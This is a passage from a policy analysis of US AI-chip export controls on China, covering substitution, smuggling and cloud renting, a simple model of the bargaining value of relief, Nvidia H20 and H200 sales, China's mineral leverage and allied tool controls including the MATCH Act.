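China has replaced American processors before. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department blacklisted four Chinese supercomputing institutions because it believed they had used their machines for nuclear weapons work. One had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and the blacklisting stopped it from buying new Intel processors for an imminent upgrade.

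In June 2016 China introduced Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer in Wuxi with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors. It was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the test used for the world ranking, and it held first place for two years. Opponents of export controls have cited TaihuLight ever since as proof that a ban only leads China to do without American products.

But China had been developing the processor for longer than sixteen months. An earlier supercomputer had used a chip from the same family in 2011, so the ban at most gave the government another reason to pay for work that was already well under way. The new machine was also slower than Tianhe-2 on a second test, which is closer to the calculations scientists run, largely because its processors exchanged data with their memory too slowly. Tianhe-2's upgrade had to wait for Chinese replacements for the Intel chips, and the upgraded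 machine did not appear in the world ranking until 2018.

A government can build 41,000 processors for one prestigious machine without worrying much about the price, but AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips a year at a cost that lets them compete. In 2015 Washington blocked the processors but left Chinese manufacturers far freer to buy foreign chipmaking tools than they are now. Since October 2022 it has restricted both, which makes it harder for China to produce substitutes on a commercial scale.

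### Getting more out of each chip

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the controls rest on an outdated idea of how AI improves. When Washington restricted early semiconductors during the Cold War, computing power depended almost entirely on hardware. Developers can now also improve a model by writing more efficient algorithms, or make it cheaper to run after training. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a much lower price than its American competitors by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. The paper compares this with Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 smartphone that alarmed American officials because the company had developed it despite export controls.

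This argument became popular after DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and then R1, a reasoning model based on V3. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how R1, which was comparable to OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the computing cost, encouraged people who believed efficiency had made huge quantities of advanced hardware unnecessary.

DeepSeek itself has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, according to McGuire, including in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. American companies can use efficient methods too, including the many that DeepSeek has published. If both sides get twice as much out of every chip, the side with six times as many chips keeps its advantage. McGuire adds that the computing power used to train a leading model has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, so developers have evidently used efficiency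 gains to train larger models.

Efficiency gains reduce the value of relief from chip controls more if Beijing mainly wants useful AI in factories, hospitals and government offices than if it wants to match the best American models. Every gain reduces the number of chips needed for those uses, but a gain that both countries share leaves China's models as far behind as before. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that China has leaned towards the first aim because of the controls, though its leading developers are still trying to build the most capable models. A 2025 government plan calls for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

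Widespread use also takes a lot of chips. Tao reports an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the middle of 2026. Ma Jihua, an analyst Tao interviewed, said companies planning to run their models on Nvidia's H200 had to revise those plans after shipments stopped. Efficiency probably makes China willing to give somewhat less for chips, but Chatham House does not measure how quickly this happens, and it accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

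### Renting and smuggling

Renting may be China's largest source of computing power, and it is the hardest to measure because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's computing power.

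The remote access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may shrink this supply quickly. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already rent out more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for certain sales to companies headquartered in the United States.

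*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), describes an immediate reaction. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But a gap remains, according to the article, because Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

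Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI first counted the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000. Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of these, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI adjusted the count down because many of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China, and up because it thinks only about a quarter of smuggling is detected. It then combined the result with a second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each might sell.

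Trade records suggest that smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. The servers' average price was about $400,000, far more than ordinary servers cost, so they inferred that many contained AI chips. They also estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind that estimate, so outsiders can't easily check it.

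Relief is less valuable to China while these two routes stay open. A company that can rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia has little need for a licence to import older ones. But Rhodium Group points out that both routes are vulnerable to tighter American rules, and that China's long-term position depends on building its own chip supply chain. If Washington closes the routes, the controls will hurt China more and relief will become more valuable.

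### Why a fast decline encourages waiting

A simple calculation shows why the speed of substitution matters so much in a negotiation. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of China's losses from the controls.

Suppose the controls cost China an amount C in the first year, and that this cost then falls at a rate d as China finds substitutes. Suppose also that Beijing discounts future costs at a rate r, because it cares more about this year's losses than about those of later years. If Washington lifts the controls after t years, China avoids every cost from then on. Adding up those avoided costs, and discounting each one back to the day the controls end, gives the value of relief:

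V(t) = C·e^(−dt) / (r + d)

Let C be 100 and r be 0.1. The cost shrinks by about 39 per cent a year when d is 0.5 and by about 10 per cent a year when d is 0.1.

| | Fast substitution (d = 0.5) | Slow substitution (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of relief today | 167 | 500 |
| Value of relief in two years | 61 | 409 |

The value today is also the total harm China would suffer if it never made a deal and put up with the controls. Suppose Washington asks for limits on AI that would cause China harm of 200. If substitution is slow, China should agree, because the controls would otherwise cause harm of 500. If substitution is fast, it should refuse, because the controls would cause harm of only 167 while its own chip industry develops substitutes.

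A smaller demand, costing China 100, would be worth accepting today in either case, but with fast substitution it would no longer be worth accepting two years later. Beijing might hold out even today if it thought Washington would ask for less as US leverage shrank. The decision depends on what Chinese leaders expect, so too much confidence in Huawei could lead them to refuse an offer they would have been better off accepting.

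A weapon that is still under construction puts time pressure on the rival instead. Suppose a missile will do the rival 100 units of harm a year once deployed, and deployment is four years away, as it was when NATO announced its missiles in December 1979. At the same discount rate, stopping the missile is worth 670 units to the rival at the announcement, 819 two years later and 1,000 just before deployment. The rival has reason to settle before that value peaks, although it may hope, as Moscow did, that protests or divisions among the allies will stop the deployment without any concessions. After deployment, the value of removing the missile may begin to fall as the rival develops defences or counterweapons.

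The illustration assumes a steady decline. If American companies improve their chips faster than China finds substitutes, the cost of going without those chips rises each year and d is negative. The formula still works if r + d is greater than zero. With a d of −0.05, relief would be worth 2,000 today and about 2,210 in two years, so China would gain by settling early.

### Rhodium's projections for 2027 and 2030

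In December 2026, Rhodium Group modelled strict enforcement and a transactional path through American cloud providers. These two scenarios give some idea of which case is closer to the truth. For 2030, Rhodium gave one figure assuming China struggles to expand its chip production and another assuming it succeeds.

If total American computing power is about the same in both scenarios, dividing one gap by the other shows how much more computing power China would have on the transactional path.

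| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gap with strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |
| Compute gap on the transactional path | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| China's computing power multiplied by | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

In 2027, the transactional path would give China about 1.7 times as much computing power as strict enforcement. By 2030, that ratio doubles if Chinese chip production disappoints, and stays about the same even if production goes well. At the illustration's fast rate of decline, the benefit of the controls would have shrunk to about a fifth of its original size over those three years. Based on Rhodium's figures, it might not shrink at all, because the United States keeps adding computing power and China keeps needing more.

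China's position would still depend heavily on its own chip production. Under strict enforcement, strong production would give it more than three times as much computing power in 2030 as weak production. A Chinese government that expects strong production might feel secure enough to refuse a deal, even though relief from the controls would raise its computing power by the same proportion as in 2027. China might make a large concession to go from a third of the computing power it needs to just over half, but perhaps not to add to a supply that is already sufficient.

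These are one firm's projections, and they compare two policies that Washington would have followed for several years. If Washington enforced the controls strictly until 2030 and then relaxed them, China would not immediately have all the chips and data centres it would have built up under looser controls. Opening American cloud services would help China fastest, because the machines would already be running. The comparison would also be inaccurate if American companies built more data centres under one policy than the other, for example to serve Chinese customers. Counting chips also leaves out efficiency gains, which could make the same gap in chips matter less.

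Washington does not strictly enforce its controls today. Rhodium puts the 2027 gap at 6x if enforcement does not tighten, slightly smaller than the 7x of the transactional path. The gap is larger on the transactional path because Rhodium assumes that Washington would first stop smuggling and unregulated renting. Chinese companies that can already get American chips through those routes would gain little from permission to rent them from American providers, so Washington would have to enforce its rules before it had much relief to offer. Rhodium considers something between the two scenarios the most likely outcome.

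Forecasts of new supply also suggest that relief from the controls could be worth a lot to China, at least in the near term. The Institute for Progress calculated that with a complete ban on AI chip exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for China, the ratio would fall below four. That is roughly an eightfold increase in China's new supply, but the estimate covers only one year's additions and uses a perfectly enforced ban as its baseline, which is far from what happened.

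### A particular chip and access in general

Whether relief keeps its value also depends on what Washington offers. Permission to buy the H200 was very valuable when Trump approved it in December 2025. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in a year until at least 2028. The Institute for Progress thought the January 2026 rule might allow up to a million, about four times China's 2026 production, adjusted for performance. But few arrived, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them.

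The same permission will be worth less in 2027. If Huawei keeps to its new schedule, it will have a chip that outperforms the H200 on paper early that year, though probably not in large numbers. Ma told Tao that Chinese chips were already catching up with the H200. But McGuire expects Huawei's best chips to fall further behind Nvidia's newer ones.

An offer of a fixed number of chips would lose value even if China found no substitutes. New AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. A million H200s delivered two years from now would therefore be only about a sixth as large a share of the world's new capacity as a million delivered today. Beijing would have reason to ask for access that improves along with American chips, such as the right to buy whatever Nvidia released a year or two earlier. That access would hold its value much better, but Washington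 would have to let China buy some of each new generation of chips instead of only an old one.

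## Whether China would accept chips as payment

A rival benefits from a cancelled missile without any further action, but AI chips help China only if its government lets them in and its companies install them. Since 2025 Washington has twice reopened the Chinese market to an Nvidia AI chip, first the H20 and then the much stronger H200, and both times Beijing held its companies back from buying the chips.

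### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to comply with the American export limits of the time. The chip has too little processing power to be very useful for training large models, but its memory suits it to inference, or running a finished model. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it could no longer sell the H20 to China without a licence. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that Washington raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent the same day, shortly after Beijing had put seven rare earths under export control. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived.

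At first, American officials denied that they would trade chips. After talks in London in June, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the Senate there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". But Washington was already trading a related control, on chip-design software. The Commerce Department restricted sales of the software to China in late May and lifted the restrictions by early July, apparently as part of a trade framework, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025).

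On 14 July Nvidia announced that it would get its H20 licences. Officials then claimed that they had always meant the ban as a bargaining chip, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that they were lifting it in return for rare earth magnets. If that was the plan in April, they had not said so publicly, so Beijing had no stated terms to meet.

In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, an exchange among China specialists, by late September China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, and Beijing had accused Nvidia of breaking its anti-monopoly law. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so Washington's share would have been about $7.5 million.

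### The H200 and the stockpile in Hong Kong

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed selling either chip to China. The government's share rose to 25 per cent. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes this share as a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

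Case-by-case licensing began in January 2026. By the time Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two leaders discussed AI safety but signed nothing, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up. Nvidia had still earned nothing from the H200 in China, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company was unsure "whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

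Beijing has said little publicly about what it told Chinese companies, so most of the evidence comes from press reports citing unnamed people. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that they also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. The total might be under 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had asked for, according to Zafar (2026) in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*.

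Few chips were shipped at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that the quantity was "trivial" (quoted in Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Financial Times report, adds that China's economic planning agency had to approve every purchase. Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. In mid-September, Stan reported that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s that Washington had licensed, so the August deliveries seem to have been exceptions.

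By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100. The stockpile therefore had more than a fifth as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies had in total at the end of 2025.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, though the figure may include chips that stayed in Hong Kong. A 25 per cent share of those sales would be $600 million. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

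### What Washington received

| American step | What Washington received | What reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting limits on chip-design software, July 2025 | A trade framework meant to ease Chinese limits on minerals | Renewed access to the software |
| Allowing H20 sales, July 2025 | 15 per cent of revenue and, by Lutnick's account, rare earth magnets | About $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 |
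| Approving the H200, December 2025, and licensing it case by case, January 2026 | 25 per cent of revenue, plus sellers' assurances on supply, testing and users | Nothing by May 2026 |
| Clearing about ten H200 buyers by May 2026 | No announced concession | About 10,000 chips each for several large companies |

None of these steps brought a Chinese commitment on AI risk, and there is no sign that Washington asked for one. ChinaFile described American aims in the 2025 talks as a deal on TikTok, access to minerals, Chinese purchases of soybeans and aircraft, and a crackdown on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The two governments' AI agreements (the incident channel of September 2026 and the Shenzhen promise on military decisions) came in months when Washington was not offering better chips. Beijing has therefore never had to choose between refusing American chips and accepting limits on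 its AI companies to get them.

American officials also appeared eager to sell the H200, which suggests they were not bargaining very hard with it. Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, nonetheless complained in July that Trump had turned export controls "into a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

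### China's leverage over minerals

China can also withhold exports. The Straits Times reports that it produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in chips and military radar, and about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite. It also dominates the supply of rare earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. When Beijing restricted licences for rare earths and magnets in 2025, factories around the world faced shutdowns. One contributor to ChinaFile wrote that this had convinced Washington that China held "all the cards". The contributor thought Washington was wrong, but that its belief explained a series of American concessions, including on the H20 chip.

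Minerals have since helped Beijing prevent new controls as well as loosen old ones. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce: Washington holds off on new technology restrictions, and China keeps minerals flowing. Each side has tested it. American officials complained that magnets were arriving too slowly, and in November Washington restricted chip exports and remote access. For most of the preceding year, though, the administration had been cautious. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had put off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to avoid a clash with Beijing. Meeks said in July that the department had added no Chinese company to its list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

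Anyone who wants to trade chips for cooperation on AI risk faces the problem that Beijing can offer minerals instead. Minerals are a small concession, because Chinese companies make money on every shipment and the government can stop the next one if Washington goes back on the deal. Limits on Chinese AI would be a much larger concession and would need inspection. American negotiators under pressure from carmakers and defence contractors are likely to accept the minerals.

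On 24 November 2026, a day after Washington blacklisted one of Alibaba's subsidiaries in Singapore, China's commerce ministry extended its pause on some of its mineral controls. The extension runs from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The paused clause would in principle bar exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tighten checks on graphite. A separate ban on sales to the American military stays in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

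Beijing could have retaliated for the new chip rules by letting the pause run out, but it extended the pause by two months. Zhou Mi, the commerce ministry researcher, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The Straits Times links the decision to Xi's desire for stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official quoted there, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Trump helped Jensen Huang return to Nvidia, but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. Because the extension is short, Beijing will soon be able to make the same threat again.

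### Why Beijing turned the chips away

Chinese companies are still trying to get American chips, which they would not do if China no longer needed them. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the unofficial mainland market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. At list price, those cards were worth over $35 billion, nearly fifteen times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the latest quarter.

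Other Chinese developers share DeepSeek's complaint about a lack of computing power. Some compensate by spreading a task over more chips and using more electricity, according to FDD. The Information's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* describes Chinese companies straining to run their chatbots and agents. A developer that hopes for an import permit has some reason to exaggerate, but the prices and orders are stronger evidence of a shortage. But the Chinese government, which is also responsible for Huawei's future, has decided it can do without most of the H200s.

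Beijing's rules for buyers suggest that it distrusts a supply Washington can cut off. It admits a limited number of H200s for training and wants companies to use Chinese processors for inference. If Washington stopped sales again, companies would keep the models they had trained and would already be running them on Chinese hardware. Analysts quoted by Feng saw the July permits as a way to "temporarily ease" the shortage while domestic chipmakers catch up. After Huang's return, a Global Times editorial warned readers not to expect looser controls and called for greater self-reliance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

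But distrust does not explain everything. China's industry ministry told companies in September that it intended to approve purchases of the RTX Pro 5500, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), even though Washington could ban that card as suddenly as it banned the H20. Chinese companies also rent a lot of computing power abroad, where an American rule can cut them off even faster. Beijing may object less to American supply itself than to American chips that take customers from Huawei's best products. This motive overlaps with distrust, because Beijing wants a strong Huawei partly in case American supply stops.

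Beijing may also have been holding out for a better offer. In July 2025 Rhodium Group pointed out that if Washington allowed stronger exports each time Chinese chips improved, supporting Huawei would also help China by forcing the US to relax its controls further. Something like this happened when China turned the H20 away that autumn and Trump approved a far stronger chip by December. One contributor to ChinaFile suspected that Beijing was pressing Nvidia to gain leverage over Huang, who seemed to have influence with Trump. But Beijing began to admit H200s in the summer of 2026 without a better offer from Washington, which it would have had little reason to do if it had only been holding out. Growing demand for computing power more likely explains the change.

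The Soviet Union also turned down an economic offer that it could have used. In 1972 it signed a trade agreement with the United States that promised it normal tariffs. Congress then made those tariffs depend on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews, and capped new export credits for the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years. In January 1975 Moscow refused to bring the agreement into force. Historians disagree about whether the public condition offended Soviet leaders more than the small sum. China could likewise reject a chip offer tied to rules for its AI companies, either because the condition was public or because the offer was too small.

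A better American offer would reveal more about Beijing's motives. If Washington licensed a Blackwell chip and Beijing let companies buy as many as they liked, Beijing had probably been holding out for a better chip. If it rationed the new chip as it rationed the H200, distrust or the protection of Huawei would be the better explanation. If companies had permission to buy but ordered few, China's need for American chips would have declined. The price of smuggled servers would be a useful check on demand, because it reflects what buyers will pay without waiting for a permit.

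### What China has asked for

In public, Chinese officials usually ask for fewer restrictions overall and seldom name a product. In a phone call with Trump in September 2025, Xi objected to "unilateral trade restriction measures" and hoped for an "open, fair, and non-discriminatory business environment" for Chinese companies in the United States. When reporters asked about the H200 in July 2026, China's embassy in Washington said only that China's position was consistent and that China opposed the "weaponisation" of technology.

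Bessent said the United States had agreed not to take certain actions as part of the TikTok framework of September 2025. He described what China got as "the promise of things that won't happen", as quoted in ChinaFile. He had a political interest in making the American concessions sound small, but his description fits the unwritten bargain over minerals. In both cases Beijing made concessions to prevent new controls, and Washington did not have to deliver any chips.

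In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. According to McGuire, a shortage of this memory kept Huawei from finishing most of the chips it could otherwise have made. A government that distrusts American supply has good reason to prefer memory to finished processors, since more memory would help Huawei replace Nvidia. Chipmaking tools would be even more useful, because China could make chips with them for years.

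Washington has the opposite preference. Rhodium Group distinguishes "transactional" controls, which the administration imposes and lifts to bargain, from "foundational" ones, which hold back China's own chip production. Rhodium classes the restrictions on chipmaking tools as foundational and expected them to survive even if Washington sold China better processors, partly because Nvidia does not want a stronger Huawei either. The United States has so far offered finished chips, which Beijing rations. Offering memory and chipmaking tools might persuade Beijing to give more in return, but it would also make it easier for China to do without American chips in any later bargain.

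## How far the controls depend on allies

If Beijing asked for chipmaking tools in return for limits on its AI companies, Washington could not deliver the most important ones by itself. The Dutch company ASML makes them and needs a licence from the Dutch government to ship them to China. Allied companies also make much of what goes into an American AI chip. Withholding computing power from China therefore requires several governments to cooperate, or at least acquiesce.

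### Where the parts of an AI chip come from

Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, makes 80 to 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to American Compass. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Chip factories in turn depend on specialised machines. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. It also dominates the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV). The best DUV machines, immersion machines, project light through a film of water to print smaller features. Chinese manufacturers use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and produces more defective chips. ASML buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and makes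 its light sources in San Diego.

Japan's Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat, etch and clean the silicon, and Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography. The United States has three large toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Together, American, Japanese and Dutch companies have about 90 per cent of the world market for chipmaking tools. China can't easily buy the tools elsewhere if all three governments block sales, but one government that still allows sales can undo much of the effect of the other two's restrictions.

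### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

When the United States restricted its own chip toolmakers in October 2022, it had no agreement with Japan or the Netherlands. American companies lost Chinese customers whom ASML and Tokyo Electron could still supply. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither country's rule names China. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying.

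Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. ASML said it was filling older orders while other customers delayed theirs, but Chinese buyers also had good reason to take delivery before the rules changed.

Allied rules on maintenance are still looser than American ones. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers cannot service machines in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. American officials have complained about such differences for years, but according to American Compass, BIS has approved most applications to sell chipmaking tools even to Chinese companies on its own blacklist.

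### Claiming jurisdiction over foreign goods

Washington can also apply its own rules to goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can require an American licence for a foreign product made directly from certain American technology or software. The rule also applies if the factory relies on major equipment that is a product of such technology. Under a separate test, most foreign products exported to China come under American rules once controlled American parts exceed 25 per cent of their value, but BIS has set the threshold at zero for some lithography machines.

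The rule had its greatest success against Huawei. In May 2020 BIS extended it to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs. TSMC could not run its plants without American tools, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments that September. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue the year before. Other customers quickly bought the freed capacity, and TSMC's revenue still grew by about a quarter in 2020.

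Washington has been more careful with governments that might resist. In December 2024 it applied the rule to high-bandwidth memory, including memory made in South Korea, and to foreign chipmaking tools, but it exempted tools shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. Earlier, in October 2023, it had used the zero threshold to stop ASML from selling two older immersion models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over licensing of those models a year later.

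Washington could threaten to cut off the light sources ASML gets from San Diego if ASML ignored an American rule, but it might hesitate to do so. Without the light sources, ASML could not build machines for Intel, Micron or TSMC, and Nvidia would soon run short of chips. Rhodium Group argues more generally that American dominance in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on suppliers in Asia and Europe that have no substitute.

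### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties want to give the allies a deadline to match American controls. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. It would direct American officials to negotiate with every allied country that makes essential chipmaking tools. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that ally's exports.

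The bill would extend American jurisdiction to any foreign tool that contains any controlled American content, however little, or any chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. Since all modern chipmaking machines contain chips, the bill would cover nearly all of them.

Baumgartner soon offered a milder version of the bill, set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) attributes the changes to objections from allies and American technology companies.

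| | As introduced | Revised version offered in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to export the covered tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing tools in advanced Chinese factories | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, no policy of denial |
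| Countrywide ban on immersion lithography | Yes | Yes |
| Countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools | Yes | Removed |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. Both would also require Washington to reimpose its own controls within 60 days of finding that an ally had adopted the controls and then materially weakened them. In the revised version, an ally that kept its rules but granted licences too freely could also trigger this requirement.

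The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April (BillTrack50). Its chairman, Brian Mast, said that without such tools China could not make its own chips and probably would not be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). By July senior senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a disputed measure to one is a good way to get it into law.

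Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip export bills to the defence package. His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). But the MATCH Act may still be dropped from the package. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called it too broad and said it might have to wait until next year, IO+ reported on 8 December in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to spend the next two days in Washington lobbying against it.

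At a meeting of European Union trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He also claimed that Europe's existing controls had no leaks, which American toolmakers would dispute.

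### What the allies stand to lose

The Netherlands has the most obvious stake. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the bill could put up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML was more exposed in 2024, when 70 per cent of its DUV sales went to China. Tokyo Electron made about two-fifths of its sales in China in the year to March 2025.

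South Korea's exposure is different because its companies manufacture in China. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes much of its ordinary memory in Wuxi. Both plants need American tools. In August 2025 the US government said it would withdraw the companies' standing permission to import these tools freely, and it later replaced that permission with annual approvals that expire each December. The companies therefore have to plan factories that run for decades without knowing whether the next year's imports will be approved.

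TSMC has less to lose from chip controls than ASML has from tool controls, since TSMC can usually sell its capacity to other customers. It also gains when the US relaxes chip controls, because it makes the chips that Nvidia sells to China.

Allied governments also have to follow an American policy that keeps changing. Chatham House argues that the changes make it very hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their industries. The changes also make American requests harder for allied governments to defend at home. A Dutch minister who blocks ASML's sales to China on security grounds has to explain why Washington lets Nvidia sell AI chips there and takes a quarter of the revenue.

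A change in American controls can quickly affect an ally, as it did the Netherlands in late 2025. The Affiliates Rule extended US restrictions to Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen with a Chinese parent company. The next day, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's management, saying it was acting on its own concerns about how the company was run. Beijing then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to run short of simple but essential chips. Washington soon suspended the Affiliates Rule in its deal with Beijing. The Dutch government suspended its own order in November, but the dispute over control of Nexperia continued.

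### How CoCom handled the same problem

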